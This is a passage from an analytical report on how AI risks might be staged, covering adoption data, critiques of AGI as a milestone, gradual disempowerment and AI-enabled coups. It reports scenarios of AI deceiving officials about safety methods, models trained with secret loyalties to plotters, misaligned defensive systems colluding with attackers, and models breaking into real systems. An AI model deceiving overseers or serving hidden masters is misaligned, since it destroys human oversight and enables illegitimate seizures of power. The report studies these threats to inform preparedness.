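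### The case for attending only to AGI

Someone who thinks AGI matters most might ignore the other transformations. Forethought regards this as a bet that either we are on the silent path or the same work is best whichever path we are on. It considers two arguments for this approach.

One objection is that progress may be too fast for anything else to spread before AGI arrives. Forethought replies that current systems already seem close to being able to cause other transformations. Technology rarely advances in large jumps, so systems weaker than AGI should be capable enough to change a lot. People can also adopt a technology quickly once it is good enough. Smartphones and automated translation went from niche products to widespread use in less than a decade.

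Some uses of AI don't need many users. A few journalists could put AI forecasts into the news everyone reads, much as satellite data improves everyone's weather forecast. Companies can also add AI to products people already have, as email providers did with spam filters. This is the best part of the reply because it shows that slow adoption by businesses need not delay every transformation.

The point about jumps is weaker, because progress can be smooth and still too fast. If some measure of AI's ability doubled every four months, it would be 512 times as high by the time a firm had spent three years reorganising around it. A decade is also a long time when the AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027.

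The other argument is that each person's work might have more leverage on the silent path, because hardly anyone else would be preparing, the stakes would be extremely high and the setting would be fairly predictable. Forethought replies that the other paths offer extra leverage too, and that the work people propose for the silent path often seems underwhelming, though it admits that this last point is subjective.

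The reply is incomplete, because an unlikely path can still deserve most of the effort. Suppose a funder gives the silent path a 30 percent chance. The funder also thinks that a dollar spent preparing for it would do four times as much good, if it happened, as a dollar spent on the other paths would if they happened. The expected values are then:

- silent path: 0.3 × 4 = 1.2
- other paths: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

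The silent path is the better investment unless its advantage falls below about 2.3 times. Forethought would need to show that either the probability or the advantage is low enough to change this conclusion, but it estimates neither. It does say that the silent path gets too much attention because it is easy to picture. That may be true among AI safety specialists even if everyone else neglects the path.

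### Changing the order

Forethought thinks people may be able to change the order of the transformations as well as predict it. It considers the silent path unusually dangerous because superintelligence would arrive before people had any of the tools that other transformations might provide. If that path is likely but not inevitable, funders could try to avoid it by speeding up other uses of AI, such as tools that help people coordinate. They could invest in those tools, encourage people to adopt them sooner, or slow the adoption of something else.

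There is some evidence that choices affect which changes come first. The polling firm Gallup reports on its *Artificial Intelligence* page that where employers have adopted AI, employees whose managers actively support it are 1.7 times as likely to use it at least a few times a week. But managers may be more supportive where AI is more useful, so their support may not cause all of the difference. The economist Daron Acemoglu argues in IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) that job losses depend on what companies choose to build. He says companies invest too much in replacing workers and too little in helping them.

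Funders would have trouble competing with the industry's own priorities. Companies worldwide will spend more than $1 trillion on AI equipment and buildings in 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A foundation that put $1 billion into coordination tools would be spending less than a thousandth of that. The money might still make a difference in a field that few others fund.

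Trying to change the order could also backfire. A tool that forecasts wars and an AI that plans experiments both need good reasoning, so a company that improves one may improve the other. If the forecasting tool became popular, its revenue could pay for the next large training run. Forethought would choose technologies that contribute little to superintelligence, but this is hard when one general model can do many jobs.

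The tools themselves could be dangerous. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, an AI persuades officials that a faulty safety method has worked. That would be easier if the officials already consulted it every day. Speeding up the economy also has risks. Forethought accepts that it could create a growing unemployed class, put key decisions in the hands of a small elite, and lead to wars over new technologies. A more cautious approach would be to improve tools that people will adopt anyway, for example by testing which assistants mislead their users. This would be useful on every path, so it doesn't require knowing which order is best.

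### Mathematics changed early

Research mathematics is the clearest example of a field AI has already transformed. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) places the tipping point in the summer of 2025, when several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Few mathematicians had expected this so soon, but the problems had known answers, so it wasn't clear that AI could do research.

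The order of the transformations could soon matter. The share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August (Abrishami, 2026, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). Six percent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. In October, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI produces a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help.

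OpenAI released 721 manuscripts by an unreleased model that month. According to news.at's *Mathematik und KI*, proof-checking software had verified the main results of about 42 percent of them. On November 20, a mathematician at Anthropic who had been working with Claude announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026) describes the problem as 167 years old.

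Forethought's factors for predicting the order help explain why mathematics changed so early. They include the abilities a transformation needs, how much people invest in it, and how long it takes to spread. Software can check many proofs, which makes it easier to train AI and to trust its results. A mathematician can also start using AI without building a factory or getting a whole department to change how it works.

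But this transformation hasn't clearly improved people's collective knowledge. The announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 250,000 pages long, and CNA expects mathematicians to take a while to confirm that it is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports complaints that AI companies have flooded the field with papers that people can hardly understand. It also cites a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge that found differences between the computer-checked version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, so people may have a correct proof with a misleading explanation. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes grief and anger among mathematicians, and quotes a warning that "if we don’t adapt, there’s just no more math in 50 years".

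AI can give people many more answers without helping them understand those answers or make better decisions. This is a serious concern for anyone who hopes for the epistemics-first path.

### Businesses have changed less

Most workplaces have had nothing like the upheaval in mathematics.

| Measure, 2026 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US workplaces that use AI | 25% | Census Bureau, in Lichtenberg |
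| US employees who use AI at work every day | 16% | Gallup |
| US employees who use it at least a few times a week | 32% | Gallup |
| Employees who strongly agree that AI has transformed work at their organisation, where it has adopted AI | 14% | Gallup |
| Survey respondents who say AI has affected their organisation's operating profit | 37% | Tinkoff and colleagues |

The share reporting an effect on profit is about the same as in 2025, even though more organisations use AI on a large scale. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents say their organisation regularly uses AI for something. That is far above the Census figure, probably because the Census Bureau counts every workplace, including many small ones, while more than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

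AI's lack of ability only partly explains the slow change. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on a test of realistic job tasks, yet AI's economic effects remained muted. As in AI research, the parts of a job that AI can't do limit how much gets done. For instance, if AI could write better podcast questions than the staff, someone would still need to ask good follow-up questions during the recording.

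AI adoption is rising and seems likely to keep rising. US workplaces use AI slightly more than they predicted six months earlier, and 28 percent expect to use it within the next six months. AI has spread much further outside work. Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) reports that the OECD found 60 to 75 percent of adults in most of the countries it covers use generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10 percent use it for work every day.

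### Unemployment so far

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. Lichtenberg reports that economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The bank also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than expected from the normal trend. Subtracting one number from the other wouldn't give AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoff count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that companies don't refill, and the construction figure is an estimate covering a different period.

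Monthly counts of announced layoffs blamed on AI are too erratic to show a trend. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) gives figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. The unemployment rate in November was 4 percent.

An international survey of employers also found little effect overall. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026), citing the OECD, reports that 11 percent of employers using AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12 percent of those not using it. Only 9 percent of the AI users that cut staff said AI played a major part, which is about 1 percent of all employers using AI.

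The effects are larger for some groups. Among employers where AI had contributed to cuts, 47 percent said less experienced staff suffered more, and 9 percent said more experienced staff did. Goldman Sachs estimates that employment in American call centres is 39 percent below trend. Unemployment could therefore begin with young people who never get hired, and a count of layoffs would not include them.

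How suddenly it grows will also depend on the economy. IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs' forecast that AI will displace about 9 percent of American workers over a decade, although many would find other jobs. Spread evenly, that is 0.9 percent of workers a year. But companies tend to automate faster in a downturn. If half of the displacement happened during a two-year recession, the rate would be 2.25 percent a year, at a time when other employers were hiring least.

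The boom in data-centre construction may also be hiding some of the damage. Construction jobs end when the buildings are finished, and Goldman Sachs' chief economist, Jan Hatzius, expects AI investment's boost to growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027. Unemployment could then rise even if AI stopped improving, so a threshold based on AI's capabilities might not be triggered.

Employers disagree about how AI will affect the size of their workforce. In McKinsey's survey, 39 percent of respondents expect AI to reduce their workforce over the coming year. If they overestimate it by as much as last year's respondents did, the actual share will be about 17 percent. According to OECD figures cited in Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*, only 9 percent of employers using AI expect it to reduce their staff, while 19 percent expect an increase.

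### Which path does this resemble?

The evidence on businesses and jobs looks more like the start of a silent intelligence explosion than a turbocharged economy. AI is improving quickly, and METR estimates that it already speeds up research at Anthropic, but it has had little effect on most people's work. However, AI's progress is no longer very silent. AI has transformed mathematics, and AI agents have broken into real organisations' systems. American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1 percent of the American economy. If an intelligence explosion began in 2027, governments would have had some warning, but most workplaces would have had little practice with AI agents.

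This evidence only weakly favors the silent path, because a turbocharged economy would also start with small effects. Suppose someone began 2026 thinking the silent and turbocharged paths equally likely, and saw a 90 percent chance of modest effects on jobs by December on the silent path and a 60 percent chance on the turbocharged one. Seeing those effects should raise their probability for the silent path only from 50 to 60 percent.

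Evidence from the next few years could be more informative. If profits rose and hiring fell across many industries while people still directed AI research, the turbocharged path would look much more likely. If AI research accelerated sharply while profits and hiring stayed flat, that would favour the silent path. The epistemics-first path is harder to detect, because widespread use of chatbots doesn't show that people are making better decisions. It would be better evidence if governments or companies forecast more accurately, or settled disputes more easily, after they adopted AI.

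Mathematics also suggests that AI may first transform fields where computers can check the results and few people have to change how they work. AI research partly fits this description. A small number of companies do most of the leading work, already use AI heavily, and can test much of their code automatically. Judging a research direction is harder. AI research could therefore change well before most of the economy. That makes the silent path more plausible than Forethought's replies suggest, and is a reason to keep preparing for that path while also working on the changes that have already begun.

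## Should risks be staged by thresholds at all?

Every scheme so far relies on thresholds, whether they mark a level of ability, a step in automation or a change in society. Some critics object that AI's effects do not change suddenly at any threshold. Others think the worst harm could build up from many small changes, with no decisive event to place in a stage.

### Is AGI a milestone?

The best-known critics of the first kind are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They think AI could matter as much as the industrial revolution, but they class it with electricity and the internet. They apply this view to AGI in *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), an essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil.

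Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb's builders knew they had succeeded because it exploded, and it soon changed war and world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to bring neither a clear sign of success nor such rapid change. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, some commentators called it AGI, while others saw little improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans if a company announced tomorrow that it had built AGI.

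Their main argument is that diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, is slow. Before AI can change an industry, companies have to build products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to settle the rules. This took decades with electricity and computing. Workers would have time to move to tasks that AI couldn't yet do, so even a system that outperformed people at most jobs wouldn't cause sudden mass unemployment. Narayanan and Kapoor aren't sure that faster growth would follow even in the long run. They point out that the Romans knew about steam power but didn't have an industrial revolution.

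They also object to the definitions of AGI, which they sort into three kinds. The first kind defines AGI by its impact, as when OpenAI defined it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. They think such a definition describes the world more than the AI. Whether an AI can replace a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients, which no laboratory test can settle. People could apply this kind of definition only after AI had spread, too late for the definition to serve as a warning.

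The second kind refers to what goes on inside the system, such as whether it understands cause and effect. Researchers can't easily observe this, and AI might transform society long before it thinks like a person. The third kind refers to behaviour, usually scores on benchmarks. Scores are easy to measure, but companies can train AI to do well on the tests without making it useful. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, add that the popularity of the term "AGI" makes people think they agree about its meaning when they don't.

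These are good reasons not to use AGI as a stage, but they count for less against a threshold for a particular danger. A test of whether AI helps novices make a pathogen also measures behaviour, but it is much closer to the harm than a mathematics exam is. This danger does not have to wait for diffusion either. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker can do harm without the slow process of getting an organisation to adopt AI.

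### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who worry about losing control of AGI confuse capability with power. Capability is how well an AI can solve a task, while power is its ability to change its surroundings. An AI might know how to empty a bank account, but it can't do it without access to the bank's systems. People decide how much access to give it, so Narayanan and Kapoor see no level of capability at which control becomes impossible. They expect companies to want oversight for business reasons, and they want regulation to strengthen those incentives.

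This helps explain why the same model could be safe in one company and dangerous in another. But people don't always choose how much power an AI has. For example, Claude models were able to break into real organisations' systems because a set-up mistake had left the models online.

A capable AI might also persuade people to give it power. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. Some of what happens in the world is random, and they think people are already close to the limit of what skill can achieve in these areas.

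The AI Futures Project disputes this in *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* (2025), a reply to *AI as Normal Technology*. It sees no reason for the limit on forecasting or persuasion to be at the human level. Forecasting has improved several times since the 1980s, first because researchers identified unusually good forecasters and then because they found better ways to combine forecasts. Anyone who declared a limit at any of those points would have been wrong. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting might be near its limit now, but persuasion matters more here. If AI can become far more persuasive than any person, capability can produce power, and it makes sense to look for a capability threshold for loss of control.

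The two sides also disagree about how long restrictions would work. Narayanan and Kapoor favour methods borrowed from computer security, such as monitoring and audits. The AI Futures Project thinks these methods suit the early part of the transition, when AI is close to human level. In ordinary computer security, defenders assume they know which programs they can trust, such as their own email filter. A spy agency can't assume this about its staff, so it also tries to hire loyal people. The AI Futures Project thinks very capable AI will require the equivalent of loyalty, which is alignment.

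### How fast does AI spread?

Narayanan and Kapoor draw part of their evidence for slow diffusion from their earlier research on software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. They found about 50 uses of such software, most of which relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital system for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. They concluded that safety concerns slow adoption wherever mistakes could do serious harm.

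The AI Futures Project replies that hospitals and courts are among the most cautious adopters, and that the boldest adopters determine how fast AI is adopted. Doctors didn't wait for their hospitals to approve a system. In one study, 76 percent of them used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. Companies can be careless too. After an update in 2025, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but its developer soon put it back into service and millions of people kept using it.

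Counting users can make AI seem more important than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are also a poor measure. In April 2025, the American government announced tariffs that resembled what popular chatbots suggested when asked for a formula. The government denied using AI, but the example shows how one official could use it for a few minutes and affect the world economy.

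They also disagree about how fast AI can learn in the real world. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because developers couldn't let a bad driver practise freely on public roads. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive within months, so AI that needed less data could learn quickly too. A reader objected that people may be born with some of the necessary skills. Better learning would shorten the delay but probably not remove it, because developers would still have to show that the AI was safe in rare situations, which takes a great deal of driving.

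### Testing the diffusion thesis inside AI companies

The AI Futures Project considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important adopters. AI companies are the easiest to check. They face little regulation, know the technology well and can use a new model as soon as it works. If diffusion takes decades even at these companies, an intelligence explosion is unlikely.

Anthropic went from writing code by hand to having AI write most of it in about three years. The company's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then began copying short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could edit whole files. By May 2026, according to Ortiz in *Recursive R&D Atlas*, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its products. By contrast, only about one employee in six across the American economy used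 AI every day in 2026.

Anthropic's research sped up less than the 80 percent figure suggests. If research were only coding, that figure could mean a fivefold speed-up, but METR estimated about 1.9 times. The comparison is rough, because 80 percent of the code may not be 80 percent of the work. Still, it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that bottlenecks remain after people adopt a technology.

The diffusion thesis therefore seems right about most of the economy, but it doesn't give AI companies decades to prepare. Slow diffusion would delay mass unemployment, which requires many employers to adopt AI. But a misaligned AI could cause harm while only the company that built it is using it, and a terrorist could misuse AI before any employer adopts it. Slow diffusion is thus a reason to expect some dangers well before others, which supports sorting risks by stage, though not by the arrival of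 AGI.

### The exception for self-improving AI

Narayanan and Kapoor do accept one possible turning point. They wrote in 2025 that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, the feedback that could drive an intelligence explosion. It might make some effects of AI arrive suddenly even if diffusion stayed slow, so they support early-warning systems for it. They don't think AGI would serve as that warning, because a system could meet a definition of AGI and be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting the definition.

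Narayanan and Kapoor kept this exception in their 2026 work. In a July talk to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the normal-technology view holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but still thinks that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. In August, Narayanan and Kapoor published two case studies under the title *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (listed in *At a glance*, a guide to their essays).

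Both sides are watching the automation of AI research, and they disagree mostly about how much would follow from it. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect a discontinuity. Its models show smooth growth that becomes very fast, which it compares to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but too steep to ski down safely. Early-warning systems for self-improvement should therefore measure how fast research is speeding up, because there may be no clear moment when self-improvement begins.

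Narayanan and Kapoor also define a stage, a world in which AI is far more advanced than today's but still a normal technology, and they see little use in planning for what comes after it. The AI Futures Project replies that some distant problems need early work, as antibiotic resistance did.

### Harm without a decisive event

The second argument against thresholds comes from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, large event, such as a superintelligence taking over the world. An accumulative one results from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The two differ in how they develop:

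| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing local problems |
| Spread | Quickly, through almost everything society depends on | Through particular groups of connected systems |
| Path to catastrophe | The AI keeps gaining power and nothing stops it | Each disruption leaves society less able to handle the next |

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a story set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this is fatal, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots begin. People no longer trust official information, so governments can't restore order or work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

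The cyberattack is a decisive moment of a kind, but the AI that carries it out may not have crossed any new threshold. Suppose a country could recover from a blackout of up to 20 days in 2030, and other damage from AI shortens this limit by two days each year. The country could recover from a 10-day blackout in 2033, when the limit would be 14 days, but not in 2036, when it would be eight. The same AI could cause both blackouts, so a scheme based only on AI's capabilities would miss the decline in the country's ability to recover.

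Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. That connectedness explains how a collapse could become global, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. The world also recovered from the pandemic, so her argument is more convincing about global catastrophe than about permanent collapse.

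### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control permanently without any collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts with two reasons why institutions serve people. People control them openly, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and institutions also need people. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and a ruler who depends on soldiers has to worry that they might refuse an order.

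AI could remove this need. If machines do the work, the government can tax the companies that own them, and if machines do the fighting, there are no soldiers to refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and often pay less attention to what citizens want. People might keep the vote but have less leverage to back it up.

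The process could happen without a sudden jump in ability or an AI that wanted power, even if each AI did just what its owner asked. A company that kept people in charge of every decision might lose business to one that didn't, and a country that protected human jobs might fall behind its rivals. Losses in one area would lead to losses in others. Companies that grew rich from AI could spend more on lobbying for laws that helped them replace more people. If AI also produced most news and entertainment, people might come to see these changes as natural.

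This risk doesn't belong in any single stage. It could start with today's AI, grow during mass unemployment and become permanent after AI could run the economy by itself. It would be easier to prevent while institutions still needed people than in the last stage, where a funder might put it because that is when people finally lose control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly places most of the protection outside the AI itself, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people who lose their jobs can still afford what they need.

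### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks both accounts leave out resistance. They include how one harm makes another worse, but not how people might notice the harm and organise against it. Many historical trends have stopped or reversed because people fought them, so Jedlička expects gradual scenarios to branch, go backwards or change suddenly.

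Some resistance seems likely, and Narayanan's July talk mentions a political backlash that has already begun. But whether resistance succeeds may depend on timing. A general strike would quickly force a government to negotiate if taxes on wages supplied 70 percent of its revenue, but if they supplied only 5 percent, the government could wait for the strikers to give up. So a gradual process can have a point after which people can hardly reverse it, even if nothing unusual happens at the time. Kulveit and colleagues leave open whether disempowerment has such tipping points and where they would be.

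Jedlička also points out that people respond to what they expect as well as to what happens. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Similarly, the approach of superintelligence could cause a social crisis, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", even if superintelligence never arrives. In the Intelligence Rising games, losing players often went to war to stop the winner from deploying its system. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that an announcement of AGI would change nothing. They may be right that it shouldn't, but a rival government might disagree and act on the announcement.

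### What could replace stages?

One alternative is to track continuous indicators. For gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, for example through the share of income that goes to workers. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks that spread from bank to bank. She would also keep central oversight of the most advanced AI, since a sudden takeover would require a fast, coordinated response.

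Kapoor and Narayanan prefer another approach, which is to make society resilient enough to cope with harm whenever it comes. Governments could pay experts to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids, and could require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would help against attackers whether or not they used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access to dangerous models might gain only a few months, because freely available models soon catch up. They admit that governments have neglected resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to work together, while restricting a few companies is simpler.

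Resilience works best against attacks that society can survive and learn from. The AI Futures Project points out that it would fail if the AI systems defending a country were themselves misaligned, since they might make a deal with the attackers. Resilience also does little to give people influence over institutions that no longer need them.

*Radical Optionality* recommends preparing for a broad range of scenarios, on the grounds that nobody knows which abilities or dangers transformative AI will bring. It assumes that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years and treats this threshold as a reason for urgency, but a government could follow the advice without knowing when AI would cross the threshold or which risks would come first.

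### What triggers are for

Without thresholds, it is harder to know when to act. Suppose workers' share of national income falls from 60 percent to 40 percent over 20 years, or one percentage point a year. No single year would look like an emergency, so a government could keep measuring the decline and always find a reason to wait. By contrast, OpenAI paused some of its training when a model might have crossed the company's Critical threshold for cyberattack.

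A threshold can be useful for deciding when governments should act, even if nothing special happens there. A country needs a voting age, for example, even though people don't suddenly become wise at 18. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about whether AGI marks a real change in AI's effects, so it doesn't show that governments should avoid fixing points at which they will act.

Governments could therefore attach triggers to continuous indicators. A trigger would have to allow for the time a response takes and for temporary ups and downs, perhaps by using an average over several years. If workers' share of income were falling by one point a year, and a country needed five years to introduce a new tax system, the country would have to start work when the share was 50 percent to have the system ready when it reached 45 percent.

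## How do the same risks move between stages under each scheme?

A government that attaches triggers to several dangers still has to decide which to prepare for first, and the schemes disagree about the order. To compare the schemes, this report describes each risk by its window, which doesn't depend on any one scheme. A risk's window is the period between the conditions that make the risk possible and those that end it or greatly reduce it. The method and the comparison table below are this report's own synthesis, so the placements are judgements and not published findings.

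### Describing a risk by its window

The method has four steps:

1. Define the harm, including where it happens and how bad it is. "An engineered virus kills a million people" is easier to place than "bioterrorism".
2. List the conditions that have to hold before the harm can happen. These usually include something AI can do, somewhere people have deployed it, and someone who wants the result.
3. List the conditions that would end the danger or make it much smaller.
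4. For each milestone, estimate the probability that the window opens first.

The fourth step gives more information than a label. Suppose one risk has a 55 percent chance of becoming possible before AGI and another has a 95 percent chance. Both would be labeled "before AGI", but a funder could more reasonably bet that the first will come later.

The third step matters because some windows stay open much longer than others. If a harm has a 1 percent chance of happening in each year that it is possible, the total chance is about 5 percent over five years and 39 percent over 50. A scheme that records only when dangers begin would treat two dangers that begin on the same day alike, even if one is eight times as likely to happen.

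### A seizure of power by a small group

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a few people might use AI to take over a country. Davidson explained the argument in episode 46 of the AXRP podcast (2025). In a military coup, officers take control by force. In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office removes the checks on their power one by one, as happened in Venezuela. Military coups are very rare in established democracies, but many people worry about executive coups there even without AI.

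Both kinds depend on people going along with them. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers expect it to succeed. The plotters capture a radio station and announce that the army supports them. Soldiers who object can't tell how many others do, so they keep quiet, and a tenth of an army can defeat the rest. The new rulers then need everyone else to keep working. In Ghana, a military government had to give way to a more democratic one because so much of society was unhappy with its rule.

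AI could weaken both of these constraints. For an AI-enabled seizure of power to be possible, roughly four things have to be true:

- AI does the work of enough soldiers and officials that the remaining people can't stop a coup by refusing to help.
- Those AI systems obey the plotters.
- The plotters' opponents lack AI good enough to expose or resist the plan.
- Someone in a position to try decides to do it.

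The interview summary in Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence?* lists three ways someone could use AI to seize power. With singular loyalties, AI systems openly obey one person. Davidson thinks current American law might allow an army of robots that simply follow the president's instructions. With secret loyalties, someone at an AI company trains a model to look law-abiding while it serves a hidden master. With exclusive access, a group has much better AI than anyone else and uses it to outmanoeuvre its opponents.

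### Why replacing soldiers matters more than AGI

An AI that outperformed people at every cognitive task would be of limited use in a coup if the army and police were still people who might refuse an order. Much less capable AI could be enough if it had already replaced them, because guarding a parliament or firing on a crowd doesn't take the abilities of a great scientist. Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed even if only 10 percent of an automated army were secretly loyal to the plotters, provided the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

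Exclusive access depends more on what the AI can do. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit security flaws by itself, brings one version of this route closer. Plotters could hack autonomous weapons, disabling some and taking over others, until nobody could stop them. But this works only in a country that has already deployed many autonomous weapons, so even here, a date for AGI would be a poor guide to when the danger starts.

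Armed forces have begun to move in this direction. According to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that a person always chooses the target. In Ukraine, AI-guided drones increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators. These drones make a decision that soldiers used to make, but people still launch them, so they are far from an army that could hold a capital city.

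Governments also want to replace officials with AI. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* reports that Russia's digital development minister said AI could replace half of the country's officials, and that the United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents take over half of federal government operations within two years. According to the essay, this appeals to autocrats because a capable general or minister is also a capable rival. Dictators have therefore usually chosen loyal people over talented ones, and governed badly as a result. AI might give them ability without the risk of betrayal.

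The same essay doubts that this will work soon, because AI systems still need engineers and data scientists to run them. That limits a dictator's independence, but much less than needing an army does, since a ruler can pay and watch a few hundred engineers far more easily than several hundred thousand soldiers. The essay's better evidence for delay is a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which searched more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement. Local governments disliked it so much that they began to withdraw it in 2019, which shows that officials can resist automation while the government still depends on them.

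Davidson doesn't expect a general model to control weapons directly. Military contractors would probably build hundreds of specialised systems, and people or other AI systems would review the designs. A company's leaders would therefore also have to pass a secret loyalty through these systems and reviews without anyone noticing. A president who can openly order the army to buy obedient machines doesn't have this problem, so the executive route may become possible earlier.

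### How likely is it, and when?

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent and called the number "very made up". Some steps seemed likely, such as a handful of companies building superintelligence and their leaders wanting more influence. Others seemed less likely than not, such as a leader deciding to do something so extreme and the plan then working. If two such steps each had a 40 percent chance, the combined chance would be 16 percent before counting any other obstacle. Davidson also wondered whether the total should be higher, since either a president or a company might attempt a coup.

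That is an estimate of the chance that a coup will happen. The chance that one becomes possible must be higher, because many people who could seize power wouldn't. The next table applies the fourth step of the method to an established democracy. The percentages are rough judgements based on the evidence above, and someone who expects armies to automate slowly could reasonably halve the first three.

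| Milestone | Chance that a seizure of power becomes possible first | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | 15% | Armies and governments will probably still rely on people |
| Superintelligence | 55% | A company or government may get exclusive access to far better AI along the way |
| Mass unemployment | 60% | One government can automate its forces without waiting for thousands of employers |
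| Production parity | 75% | A coup needs some automated forces, while production parity also needs automated mines and chip factories |
| World growth of 30 percent a year | 85% | Growth probably lags well behind AI's abilities |

The figures would be higher for autocracies. Davidson thinks Russia and China face a very large risk of an executive coup, or of cementing their current system, because their leaders have already completed at least half of the process. The same risk can therefore be at different stages in different countries, even if they all use the same AI.

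### What would close the window?

Governments could make a seizure of power much harder by deciding, before they deploy military AI, whom it will obey. Davidson suggests that such systems should follow the law and report to many people rather than one. An army could also buy from two companies, so that one company's AI controls a robot and the other's can switch it off. Each company's AI could check the other's for secret loyalties. Plotters would then need help from both companies, or a way to corrupt both systems.

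These measures depend on governments and developers keeping to them. *Perilous Surrender*, an opinion piece in Savage Minds, reports that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and removed its products after the company barred the American military from using Claude for mass surveillance of citizens or in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has since added AI from other companies to its platform. A single supplier's refusal is therefore a weak safeguard when the customer can use other suppliers.

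A rule that AI must obey the law also has a drawback. Filan, the interviewer, pointed out that the United States exists because some British colonies broke away illegally. If California tried to leave the union, an automated army would have to support one side or do nothing, and its designers would have made that choice in advance, perhaps without meaning to. Davidson took the objection seriously. One suggestion was to have the AI predict how judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. This leaves room for judgement, but someone still has to define good faith.

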